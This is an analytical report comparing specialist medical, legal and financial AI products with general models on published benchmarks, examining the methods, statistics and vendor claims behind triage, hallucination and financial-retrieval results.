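| Emergency case | ChatGPT Health, 16 variations | GPT-5.2, same variations | Claude Opus 4.6, same variations | Six general models, basic variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 3/16 | not tested | not tested | 12/12 |
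| Asthma, symptoms only | 1/16 | 16/16 | 7/16 | 4/12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with lab results | 11/16 | not tested | not tested | 12/12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16/16 | 16/16 | 9/16 | 12/12 |

On the 32 prompts that all three systems answered, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 15, Claude Opus 4.6 under-triaged 16 and GPT-5.2 got every one right. Using a general model instead of the health product could therefore have given much better results or no better ones, depending on the model. All seven of Claude's mistakes on ketoacidosis were on prompts with an added opinion. The general models had their clearest advantage on the asthma prompts that included measurements, where all six general models chose the emergency department both times.

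Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested the referees' concern about forced answers. They rewrote the cases as messages from patients, and a physician checked the rewrites. Under-triage on the four emergency cases was 16.7% with the original prompt, 50.0% when the models answered the rewritten messages freely, and 20.8% when they answered the same messages with one letter. Forcing a one-letter answer lowered the measured failure rate here, but raised it in an earlier experiment with a different asthma case. In that experiment, three models recommended emergency care in at most 24% of one-letter answers but in every free-text answer. The format of the original test could have made ChatGPT Health look worse or better than it was.

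The free-text failures were also less alarming than the 50% figure suggests. For ketoacidosis without lab results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also graded the free-text answers, but they scored only the main recommendation, so this advice often counted as under-triage. About 60% of all free-text answers similarly depended on information the model did not have. This supports OpenAI's point about conversations, though nobody has tested whether a second message would have led ChatGPT Health to the right advice.

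The physician who audited a sample of the answers did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. If a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours were also acceptable for asthma, the original study's 33 failures would fall to five. But this was one physician's view, and three others who had worked from guidelines disagreed. The view is also harder to defend for the version of the case with low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide.

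### The model behind the product

The study's supplementary tables list the model behind ChatGPT Health as "gpt-5-mini thinking", a small version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test that model, and ChatGPT Health was not available in their region.

According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*, health chats "work like regular chats" within their separate space. The researchers started a new conversation for every prompt and told the product to rely only on the message, so the test hardly used that space's own memory or connected records. The tested product may therefore have been very similar to ordinary ChatGPT running on the same model.

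ChatGPT Health could still have differed through hidden instructions, which OpenAI's public descriptions of the product don't mention. Such instructions can substantially change a model's performance. Fraile Navarro and colleagues first tested models on the rewritten cases with only a request for a single letter, then added a long instruction to reason like an experienced clinician. GPT-5.3 Instant's share of acceptable answers rose from 86.7% to 90.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 81.7% to 66.7%.

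Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health may have protections against bias that base models lack, because they found no significant effect of race or sex, whereas earlier research had found such effects in general models. They did not test a base model, so their data cannot support this. Their results are also compatible with an under-triage rate anywhere from 8 points lower to 14 points higher for Black patients than for white patients.

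The comparison with ordinary ChatGPT also matters because far more people were getting health advice from it than from ChatGPT Health. Mount Sinai said in a press release that 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health within weeks of its launch. But OpenAI says only a limited group had access before July, so 40 million is probably the number of people who asked health questions anywhere in ChatGPT.

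### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have given the same cases to ChatGPT Health and its base model. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, and the best was 74% accurate. But it used different cases from the ChatGPT Health audit, with three levels of urgency instead of four, so its accuracy scores can't be used to tell whether ChatGPT Health is better or worse than the general models.

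The missing experiment is to send the original prompts to gpt-5-mini through OpenAI's API, and also to ordinary ChatGPT set to the same model. If the base model failed on roughly the same 33 emergency prompts, the product probably inherited the weakness, and people using ordinary ChatGPT on that model would have faced it too. If the base model failed much less often, something OpenAI added made the product more dangerous. If it failed much more often, the additions helped but did not fix the problem. If it failed about as often but on different prompts, the additions prevented some errors and caused others. The results from ordinary ChatGPT would show whether any difference came from the health product or from ChatGPT's usual instructions and filters.

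Four emergency cases would be too few for this comparison. Even if the base model did better on all four, two equally good systems would produce such a one-sided result in one direction or the other

2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5%

of the time. With six cases the figure would be about 3%, so the experiment needs more emergencies rather than more variations of the same ones.

The result would also describe an older product. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians found GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer warning signs than older models, though this was the company's own evaluation and used different cases. Since the product's main addition is now the user's own records, a tester could measure their effect by giving one model the same emergencies with and without a connected record. Those records could include normal test results, because in the January results the product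 cited reassuring ones when it under-triaged ketoacidosis.

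## Legal research products compared with general models

Legal publishers sell AI research products as safer than general chatbots, and lawyers have good reason to want a safer option. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a database of more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide that involve AI-fabricated material. The main tests of legal research products included a general model, unlike the audit of ChatGPT Health. In 2024, three legal products gave fewer false or unsupported answers than GPT-4, partly because they left more questions without a complete answer. In 2025, ChatGPT was as accurate as three other legal products, though its sources were weaker.

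### The Stanford and Yale test

For *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three legal research products and GPT-4 between March and May 2024. The products have changed since, so the hallucination rates are out of date, but they show how much a product's apparent safety depends on how researchers count hallucinations.

The Stanford and Yale researchers assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not pick questions after seeing which ones a product got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from practice bar exams. Another 70 concerned a particular court or a recent change in the law, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as which judge wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise. One of these asked for a case establishing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would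 otherwise fall on solar panels.

Two of the products, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, search large collections of cases, statutes and regulations. The third, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, searches only guides and articles by the company's own lawyers. The researchers pasted each question into the products' chat windows. They sent the same questions to GPT-4 through its API, where it answered without searching any documents.

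They then graded the answers by hand, first for whether the law was right and then for whether the citations supported it. Their own example shows how the labels work:

| Answer to "Does the Constitution protect a right to same sex marriage?" | Label |
|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right | Accurate |
| Yes, with no citation | Incomplete |
| A refusal to answer | Incomplete |
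| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Hallucinated |
| No | Hallucinated |

A response counts as a hallucination if it contains any false statement or wrongly presents a source as support. Another grader, using only the written instructions, matched the original labels on 85% of a sample of 48 responses. Accurate but incomplete answers count as correct, so this grading scheme would miss many omissions of the kind that made up three-quarters of the severe errors in the medical benchmark NOHARM.

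### Counting hallucinations in two ways

Most reports of the study quote the share of all responses that contained a hallucination. But a product that rarely gives a complete answer has fewer chances to hallucinate. If H is the share of responses with a hallucination and I the share that were incomplete, the rate among complete answers is

H / (1 − I)

The table applies this to the shares listed in *Trust But Verify*, a newsletter guide for lawyers:

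| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated, all responses | Hallucinated, complete answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| GPT-4, no search | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Across all responses, Ask Practical Law AI was wrong or badly sourced about as often as Lexis+ AI and far less often than GPT-4. Among complete answers, its rate was almost as high as GPT-4's and more than twice that of Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's advantage over GPT-4 also shrinks among complete answers, from ten points to about three, which leaves Lexis+ AI as the only product clearly better than GPT-4.

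The second count also has a weakness, because the systems left different questions unanswered. If Ask Practical Law AI mostly answered questions that its articles covered, its 46% comes from what should have been its easiest questions. Comparing the systems only on questions that both answered would be fairer than using either column.

Which count matters more to a lawyer depends on how bad an incomplete answer is. Suppose it does k times as much harm as a hallucination, so that the total harm is proportional to H + kI. Ask Practical Law AI then does less harm than GPT-4 only if k is below about 0.47:

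17 + 63k < 43 + 8k

Lexis+ AI does less harm than GPT-4 unless an incomplete answer is at least 2.6 times as bad as a hallucination. For Westlaw, the limit is about 0.59 times. This ratio is probably small for much legal research, since a lawyer who gets a refusal can search the database as usual, while a false statement may end up in a court filing. Refusals are therefore useful here, but they account for much of the low hallucination rate.

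### Westlaw and its apparent base model

The comparison between Westlaw and GPT-4 is the closest thing in this study to a measurement of a product effect, because Magesh and colleagues report that the Westlaw product appears to run on GPT-4. Across all responses, Westlaw's hallucination rate was 10 points lower than GPT-4's. If the two sets of responses were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. Among complete answers, the difference was three points, which could easily be chance. Westlaw also gave fewer accurate answers than GPT-4. Its additions seem to have reduced the number of complete answers more than they improved the ones it gave.

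This is still only an estimate, since the versions of GPT-4 may have differed. The researchers also instructed GPT-4 to cite case law and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", to make its answers comparable with the products'. In Afrasyab's medical experiment, an instruction to give a definite answer greatly increased overconfidence. Asking a model to cite cases it can't look up also risks false or inaccurate citations. GPT-4 might have hallucinated less with a more careful prompt, though it would probably have left more questions unanswered.

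Part of Westlaw's high rate comes from writing more. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, and a single false statement anywhere makes the whole response a hallucination. If every word carried the same risk, the 21% rate for Lexis+ AI would rise at Westlaw's length to

1 − (1 − 0.21)^(350/219) ≈ 31%

which is well short of Westlaw's 44%. Length can't explain Ask Practical Law AI's rate at all, because its answers were the shortest. The products also went wrong at different stages: poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, while errors of reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, even though the documents it found often seemed relevant.

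### What "hallucination-free" meant

Before the test, LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, had said that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's product "to nearly zero".

The LexisNexis claim is easiest to defend if a hallucination means only an invented case. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist, and it named a real decision by a different judge. In another answer, it described the rule from the California case *Arturo D.* as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that had overturned it. Both answers cite real cases, but either would mislead a lawyer who trusted it. Even the narrow claim may have had exceptions, because they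 also cite a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had given citations to cases decided in 2025.

Jeffrey Pfeifer, a LexisNexis executive, told the legal technology site LawNext that the word "linked" was important because a missing link means the company could not validate the citation. The product tells users this. But checking that a case exists does not establish that it supports the sentence citing it. Pfeifer also said that LexisNexis's own analysis had found a much lower hallucination rate, and that the company had released an improved version after the researchers ran their questions. The last point is fair, and the published article acknowledges that its results do not cover the new version.

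A LexisNexis promotional page (2024) nevertheless highlighted the study's finding that Lexis+ AI gave accurate responses at more than three times the rate of Ask Practical Law AI. But Lexis+ AI searched the general body of law, while Ask Practical Law AI searched a library of practice guides.

Thomson Reuters has since moved closer to the researchers' view of hallucination. Alexander is responsible for the reliability of CoCounsel at the company. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (2026), Alexander writes that citing a real case for a claim it does not support is potentially more dangerous than inventing a case, because an invented case is relatively easy to spot when someone checks. Magesh and colleagues made the same argument two years earlier.

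### The dispute over the wrong product

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. Critics pointed out that lawyers would normally use Westlaw's AI for this kind of research, and that the "nearly zero" remark had been about Westlaw. In the study's best-known example, the researchers asked Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*. She had joined the majority, but the product accepted the premise and attributed the supposed dissent to her views on international copyright, according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024). This exchange was a trial run, so it did not count towards the published rates. When a law firm's knowledge manager put the same question to Westlaw's product, it corrected the mistake.

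Thomson Reuters told LawNext that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for researching primary law. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that the company had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw product. The company granted access after the criticism, and the researchers ran the same questions again.

The retest showed that the objection was partly right. Westlaw's product gave accurate answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for Ask Practical Law AI, so the original choice had made Thomson Reuters look much less useful than it was. However, Westlaw's product also hallucinated, which was the subject of the study, in 33% of responses, compared with 17%.

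Thomson Reuters said that its own testing and customer feedback showed an accuracy of about 90% for the Westlaw product, according to Ballard, in *Beyond the Hype*, a review of tests of legal AI tools. Different questions could explain part of the gap, since the researchers deliberately chose hard ones. Suppose the product was 42% accurate on questions of that difficulty and perfect on all others. It would be 90% accurate overall only if hard questions made up no more than about 17% of the total:

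(100 − 90) / (100 − 42) ≈ 0.17

That is possible, but no one can check it unless the company publishes its questions and grading rules. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that their rates do not estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in daily work. They designed their questions to test the vendors' claim that retrieval had solved the problem, and a hallucination rate of one in six is enough to show that it had not.

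### The Vals reports of 2025

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published two reports on legal products in 2025. The first, in February, included no general model, so it could not show whether specialist products beat general ones. It compared CoCounsel, Vincent AI, Harvey Assistant and Oliver with lawyers on seven tasks, such as summarising documents and answering questions about them. Lexis+ AI took part at first but withdrew. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that an automated system graded the answers blind against reference answers. Harvey had the top score among the products on five of the six tasks it entered. The lawyers beat every product at marking up contracts and at research in company filings.

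After that report, the request Vals AI received most often was to include general products. Its *VLAIR* (October 2025) compared ChatGPT with three legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, and with lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. Law firms contributed 200 questions about US law with reference answers, and Vals AI discarded one that contained an error. It collected the responses in July 2025. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing which system had produced it.

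Accuracy made up 50% of the overall score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%. The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, with individual scores from 78% to 81%, and ChatGPT also scored 80%. LawNext's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the legal products averaged 76% on sources and ChatGPT 70%. Overall, the legal products scored from 76% to 78%, ChatGPT 74%, and the lawyers 69%. The six-point lead on sources adds 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 points to the legal products' overall score, which is most of their advantage over ChatGPT.

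Graders gave each answer between zero and three points, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that 20% of the answers were wrong. A product could score 80% by earning full marks on 80% of questions and zero on the rest, or by earning full marks on 40% and two points on the other 60%, in which case none of its answers would be substantively wrong. Products with the same average can therefore pose very different risks. The sample is also small, so ChatGPT's true accuracy could be a few points above or below that of the legal products.

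Unanswered questions affected the results much less here than in the Stanford and Yale test. Counsel Stack returned nothing for four questions and Midpage for three, because of technical faults. Midpage and ChatGPT each failed to find the right documents for eight questions, and Alexi for two. Together, these problems affected no more than 11 questions for any system. ChatGPT sometimes said that it could not find a source and then answered from memory, which earned it some points.

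### Who stayed out

These results may not apply to the products lawyers are most likely to use. According to LawNext, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part and gave no reason. The legal publisher vLex agreed to enter its Vincent AI but withdrew before publication, saying the benchmark was not designed for enterprise AI tools. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private.

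Vals AI allows any vendor to withdraw before publication. If vendors tend to withdraw when they do badly, the published average makes legal products look better than they are, and ChatGPT's equal accuracy is more impressive than it seems. But the missing companies own the largest legal databases, so the legal products' six-point lead on sources might have been larger had those companies taken part. The results don't show which effect is stronger. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant was a customer, though blind grading should have limited any favouritism.

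### Curated databases and the open web

Vals AI attributes the legal products' lead on sources to their proprietary databases. There is some doubt about this, because the reference answers to its published sample questions link to free websites such as FindLaw, Justia and government pages. ChatGPT could probably have found many of the same authorities through web search. It may have struggled to choose a statute over an article about the statute, which OpenAI could improve without buying a legal database. Tara Waters, a consultant who worked on the study, told Artificial Lawyer that this might be an easy fix. But the sample questions already included an instruction to search primary law, so that alone may not be enough.

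Two questions show where each type of product did better. When asked where to find the federal campaign contribution limits for 2025–2026 and how much a donor could give to a political action committee, the legal products all answered correctly, while ChatGPT suggested checking the Federal Election Commission's website. When asked how many states require hospitals to use uniform applications for financial assistance, ChatGPT correctly identified two states whose laws were in effect but cited only an article. The legal products found either no relevant laws or an incomplete list, and none mentioned Colorado, whose law had just been repealed.

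ChatGPT also did better on sources in the category that depended on the latest information, which a closed database may not yet contain. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, the other systems and the lawyers did significantly worse than usual, but ChatGPT did not. Only one question asked for a survey of all 50 states. Counsel Stack timed out on it, and Alexi summarised an incomplete secondary source. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) describes dedicated tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for such surveys, and LexisNexis promises to turn weeks of work into minutes. The Vals results do not cover those tools.

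### Why ChatGPT caught up

The most obvious difference between the two tests is that GPT-4 had no search in 2024, while ChatGPT searched the web by default in 2025. A model with search can look up a recent ruling and find a real page to cite, so it can avoid two of GPT-4's main difficulties. Epstein's results with live search and ChatGPT's good results on current information both support this explanation.

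The models had also improved. Rayan Krishnan of Vals AI told Artificial Lawyer that newer models use web data very well and hallucinate less. Neither test can separate the effect of web search from that of better models, because no model answered the Vals questions with search switched off. Vals AI says it tested ChatGPT Team but doesn't name the underlying model. LawNext calls it GPT-4, which could mean any of several versions.

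Ballard tries to measure the improvement in models by comparing GPT-4's 57% accuracy in the Stanford and Yale test with GPT-5's 86% on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks. This comparison greatly overstates what the figures can show. GPT-4's accuracy was actually 49%, because the 57% is what remains after subtracting hallucinations and so includes incomplete responses. More importantly, LegalBench mostly tests analysis of supplied text, which is a different task from finding the law.

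Some of the apparent catching up comes from comparing different measures. In 2024, GPT-4 hallucinated more than the legal products, but it already gave more accurate answers than both Thomson Reuters products, and only Lexis+ AI was more accurate. Vals AI did not report a separate hallucination rate, so legal products and general models could still hallucinate at different rates despite their equal accuracy scores.

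Vals AI also tested products from three start-ups instead of the two dominant publishers. Its questions came from law firms' everyday work and included no deliberate traps such as false premises. Each question named the jurisdiction to search. This may have helped ChatGPT more than the legal products, some of which have built-in jurisdiction filters.

Search and better models probably account for most of ChatGPT's improvement, and search likely mattered most for citations and recent law. But the two tests differ too much to show how large the original gap would have been on the Vals questions. Running ChatGPT on those questions with and without search would measure the effect of search. Running the same model inside a legal product would then show what the legal database adds beyond the open web.

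Equal accuracy on short research questions also may not carry over to court filings. The Vals test did not include researching and preparing material for a filing, which Waters says is where public chatbots have caused the biggest problems. The test did not allow follow-up questions either, so it could not show whether a lawyer would find errors more easily in one product than another.

### Contracts and information extraction

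If access to legal databases is the main advantage of specialist research products, that advantage should shrink when the task supplies most of the material. Ballard summarises two studies that are consistent with this, both by LegalBenchmarks.ai, a group of lawyers, AI specialists and researchers.

The first, from April 2025, tested six tools on extracting information for in-house lawyers. Two were legal products, GC AI and Oliver. The others were ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Microsoft Copilot and Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents the user provides. The legal products received the highest combined scores for accuracy and usefulness. The general tools could match them on accuracy, but the legal products had the advantage in usability and fit with a lawyer's work.

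The second study, from September 2025, compared seven legal and six general tools on drafting contracts. In-house commercial lawyers with an average of ten years' experience provided the human baseline. The researchers found no meaningful difference in reliability or usefulness between the legal and general tools' drafts. The six best performers were Gemini, ChatGPT and the legal products GC AI, Brackets, August and SimpleDocs. The legal products stood out more for features such as Microsoft Word integration and libraries of standard clauses.

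These features may be worth paying for, but they do not make a draft less likely to contain a mistake. The first study's scores combine convenience with accuracy, so a tool can rank higher by being more convenient without being more accurate. Both studies compare finished tools, so neither measures a product effect. The two LegalBenchmarks studies and the second Vals report are not fully independent, because two people from LegalBenchmarks.ai helped grade the Vals answers.

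### Vendors' tests in 2026

The leading products now do more than answer single questions. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) lists CoCounsel Legal, LexisNexis' Protégé, Harvey and Vincent as agents that can carry out research, drafting or document review in several steps. The rates from 2024 are therefore weak evidence of how often these products fail today, and much of the newer evidence comes from their makers.

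Thomson Reuters asked experienced attorneys to review CoCounsel Legal's work on 50 complex tasks. One task was to identify the claims in an antitrust complaint, research possible defences and write a memo for the client. Alexander reports in a post that CoCounsel finished each task in under eight minutes, compared with an estimated average of six hours for a lawyer. The attorneys preferred its response to the expert-written reference answer on nearly 40% of tasks. Alexander does not say how many of the rest were as good as the reference and how many were worse. He argues that realistic tests change the ranking of legal AI systems but gives no score for any other system.

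Thomson Reuters compared its own legal model, Thomson, with general models. Hron and Schwarz (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model*, report that Thomson beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on a range of legal and general benchmarks and was competitive with Claude Opus 4.8. The comparison uses strong general models from the same year, but it comes from the company that sells Thomson.

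*Thomson* (2026) describes a further test in which experts compared answers to 2,009 legal tasks and 1,026 general ones without knowing which system wrote each answer. Thomson could use specialised legal tools and Reuters news, while the GPT and Claude models could search the web. A preference for Thomson could therefore come from the model, the tools or both.

The researchers therefore also tested Thomson with only its news search, without its legal tools. Comparing the two versions against the same opponents can show how much the legal tools contribute, which neither the Stanford and Yale test nor the Vals reports could do. But the version without legal tools is at a disadvantage against the general models, because news articles are a poor substitute for the statutes and court opinions available on the open web. A win despite this would be good evidence that the model itself is stronger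 on legal tasks, but a loss might only reflect its weaker access to the law.

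## Finance and tax products compared with general models

Most of the public evidence on financial AI products comes from the companies that sell them. These companies usually chose the questions and sometimes graded the answers, so the size of the gains they report is open to doubt. But two of them ran the same model with and without the product, which outside testers of medical and legal products mostly could not do.

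### Claude with and without a financial database

Daloopa sells a database of figures taken from company filings, earnings releases and investor presentations. Customers can connect it to a chatbot, so that the model looks up numbers in the database instead of searching the web. To test the connector, Daloopa entered 500 questions into the web apps of five chatbots with their ordinary search tools, and into Claude Opus 4.1 with the connector added. Claude Opus 4.1 was also one of the five, so its results with and without the connector come from the same model.

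Each question had one number as its answer, and Daloopa accepted only exact figures. For example, it marked Grok wrong for giving the 2022 adjusted EBITDA (a measure of operating profit) of the Brazilian education company YDUQS as 1,459 million reais instead of 1,458.7 million.

Claude got 30.6% of the questions right on its own and 94.2% with the connector. ChatGPT scored 63.8%, Grok 4 57.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 11.2%. Perplexity Finance, which also has a specialist name, scored 33.8%, far below two of the general chatbots. Daloopa sorted the wrong answers by type:

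| Type of error | Claude alone | Claude with Daloopa |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 159 | 1 |
| Rounding or format | 90 | 18 |
| Question read differently | 71 | 5 |
| Wrong period | 27 | 5 |
| Total | 347 | 29 |

Half of the improvement came from questions that Claude did not answer without the connector. Much of the rest came from rounding, which many users would accept. When Daloopa accepted any figure within 1% of the right one, Claude's score rose to 68.7% without the connector and 97.2% with it.

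The 68.7% probably leaves out the questions Claude did not answer. Within 10% of the right figure, its score was about 81%, which is impossible over all 500 questions if it left 159 of them unanswered. Counting those as failures, Claude alone was within 1% on roughly

0.687 × (500 − 159) / 500 ≈ 47%

of the questions. The connector's advantage would then be about 50 points, smaller than the 64 points for exact answers but still very large.

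The connector also caused some errors. When asked for the Indian motorcycle maker Hero MotoCorp's revenue in the third quarter of fiscal 2021, Claude gave the exact figure without the connector but gave a different quarter's revenue with it.

### Three newer models

Kim and Huang (2026), in *FinRetrieval*, repeated the comparison with newer models and another 500 questions. Both work for Daloopa. They ran each model as an agent with web search, then gave it Daloopa's database as well. With extended reasoning switched on, the scores were:

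| Model | Web search only | Web search and Daloopa | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.8% | 89.2% | 18.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.2% | 90.6% | 21.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.8% | 90.8% | 71.0 points |

Claude's gain is due more to the limits of its search tool than to the database. The tool returned only short excerpts from search results, while OpenAI's and Google's tools could open whole pages and PDFs. Claude was also reluctant to commit to an answer. Daloopa's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Financial Retrieval* describes a question about the aluminium producer Alcoa's forecast for maintenance costs. Claude found the correct figure of $10 million in a search result, ran five more searches to confirm it, and then reported that it could not locate the amount.

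The gains for GPT-5.2 and Gemini are therefore better estimates of what the database adds to a model that can already read web pages. GPT-5.2 gained about as much from extended reasoning as from the database. With web search alone, it scored 51.2% without reasoning and 70.8% with it, so a user could have had a similar gain without buying financial data, though answers would have been slower.

With the database, Claude still got 46 questions wrong. In 29 of these it used the wrong period, and in nine it picked the wrong line, such as gross production instead of net. Many of the period errors arose because Daloopa labels a year that runs from April 2022 to March 2023 as 2022, while the models tended to look under 2023. Accuracy was only 65% for companies outside the US whose financial year ends in March, though there were just 17 such questions. Someone reading the original filing would be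 unlikely to make this mistake, so the product introduced a new kind of error while removing many others.

Companies also restate figures, correcting an earlier filing in a later one. Neither of Daloopa's tests counts giving the outdated figure as a separate type of error, so the results don't show how often models did this.

### Questions that the database can answer

Kim and Huang drew their questions from Daloopa's own database, so the database was certain to contain every answer, while a web search was not certain to find it. They also excluded about 9% of the database, including figures that software had tagged without a human check, which are more often wrong. One question in the first test asked for the gross profit that NCR Voyix, a maker of checkout systems, earned on retail hardware in early 2025. Of the five chatbots without the connector, four reported that they could not find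 the figure, and Gemini gave a wrong one.

An analyst will also ask about things that the database does not cover. If it covers a share c of those questions and makes no difference to the rest, the gain for GPT-5.2 is

c × 18.4 points

or about 9 points if the database covers half of them. The gain would be smaller still if irrelevant entries distracted the model.

The grading also introduced a smaller bias. GPT-5.2 graded all the answers, and Kim and Huang then rechecked those it had marked wrong, but only for models that had the database. They overturned 2.5% of those marks. If a recheck had overturned the same share for Claude with web access only, its score would have risen by about two points, which would hardly change the comparison.

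Daloopa warns that 90% accuracy is not dependable enough for production work in finance, because a table of 50 companies would contain about five wrong values and a reviewer might not notice them.

### A mortgage assistant and its own base model

Daloopa's connector is one layer of a product. Tidalwave, a mortgage software company, worked with a language research lab at Columbia University on the closest thing to an academic test of a complete financial assistant, SOLO, against its own base model. The test is not independent, because Tidalwave sells SOLO. No independent academic comparison of a bank's customer assistant with a general model appears to exist.

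Tidalwave and Columbia University's *TidalWave Benchmark Technical Report* (2026) describes about 90 questions that a loan officer might ask about nine invented borrowers. Some needed a yes or no answer, such as whether payroll deposits matched the employer named on the application, and others needed a list, such as all the large deposits. The researchers gave the same questions, bank statements and loan data to SOLO, which ran on Claude 4.5, and to Claude 4.5 directly. They scored lists by F1, which gives partial credit for partly correct lists.

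SOLO scored 84.2 and Claude 71.4, a difference equivalent to about 12 fully correct answers. This is a product effect in the strict sense, but the two systems answered under different conditions. The researchers told Claude not to think out loud and to return only the answer in a fixed format. SOLO could search and filter transactions with its tools and reply in ordinary prose, which GPT-5 then converted into the required format. Claude might have closed part of the gap if it had been allowed to work through a bank statement before answering, and a loan officer using Claude would have no reason to forbid that.

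SOLO's strongest result is also weaker than it looks. It answered 95% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, but the correct answer was "yes" for 20 of the 26, so always answering "yes" would have scored 77%. On questions that required a list of accounts, SOLO did worse than Claude alone.

### Fintool's 90%

Fintool, a start-up that makes a research assistant for investors, compared its product with general models on Finance Agent, a benchmark from Vals AI, which also produced the two legal reports of 2025. The benchmark has 537 questions about US companies, ranging from looking up quarterly revenue to working out how much a company could spend on acquisitions. *Why General AI Falls Short in Finance*, which Fintool's chief executive, Bustamante, wrote with Provost, reported scores of 90% for Fintool and 55.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best general model it listed.

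The two scores come from different tests. Fintool answered the 50 questions that Vals AI had made public and got 45 right, while the general models' scores came from Vals AI's own evaluation. Bustamante and Provost also say that Claude completed 28 of the 50 tasks and OpenAI's o3 completed 24. These numbers match 55.3% and 48.3% of 50 after rounding, so they are probably conversions of the Vals AI scores rather than counts of correct answers on the public questions.

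The main problems with this comparison are that the public questions may have been easier than the rest, that Fintool could see them in advance, and that Bustamante and Provost do not say who marked the answers. Chance is a smaller concern. Fintool answered 45 of 50 questions correctly, so its true accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%, and even 78% is well above Claude's score.

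There is also no sign that Vals AI ran Fintool. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, a later version of the benchmark, lists 81 models that all used the same six tools, and Fintool is not among them. In the original version, the general models could search the web and the SEC's database of company filings, and could save and query the pages they found. Fintool also had structured company data, calculation tools and its own software for reading filings. Bustamante's *Introducing Fintool v4* also lists market data and analysts' estimates from S&P Global. Some of Fintool's advantage may come from data that a bank could buy and connect to a general model.

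Fintool's *An AI Just Outperformed Wall Street Analysts on SEC Filings* describes a system that sends each request to one of several models. Without a single base model, Fintool could not easily have compared its product with the model underneath it.

Fintool's mistakes resemble those of general models. When asked how much cash Netflix would need in 2025, it used the next twelve months instead of the calendar year. When asked how higher interest rates would affect Boeing's profit, it left out the tax saving on the extra interest.

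Other sellers have made similar claims. Grosser (2026) reports 100% on the Vals AI benchmark for Sourcetable, a spreadsheet product, and 67% for Claude Opus 4.5. A month earlier, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score on Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, at 64.37%, so the 67% probably comes from different questions or marking. AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a buyer's guide from another seller, warns that no public finance benchmark gives a single product score that buyers can rely on. AllMind has not submitted its own product to any of these benchmarks.

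### Where general models stand now

General models have improved since Fintool made its claim. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.37% in May 2026, about nine points above the Sonnet 4.5 score that Fintool had used. Vals AI then made the benchmark harder. Version 2 uses questions that draw on several documents, allows less rounding, and gives no credit if an answer misses an essential fact. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 51.51% on it, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.40% in late October.

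The leader's score therefore looks almost the same as the best score in May, although Gemini 4 Argon did about 14 points better than Claude Opus 4.7 on the same questions. Gemini 4 Argon scored 84.8% on analysing company earnings, but no model scored above 34.5% on building financial models. Nobody has published a score for Fintool on version 2, and its 90% on the easier questions is weak evidence of whether it would still lead. The product has also changed. Chowdhry (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports that Fintool released a fifth version early in the year and that Microsoft bought the company in April.

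Vals AI's list includes one specialized model whose base model is known. Ant Group made Ling 3.0 Flash Fin by training the general model Ling 3.0 Flash further on financial data. The finance version scored 54.93%, compared with 30.31% for the general version, but 25 other models scored higher than the finance version.

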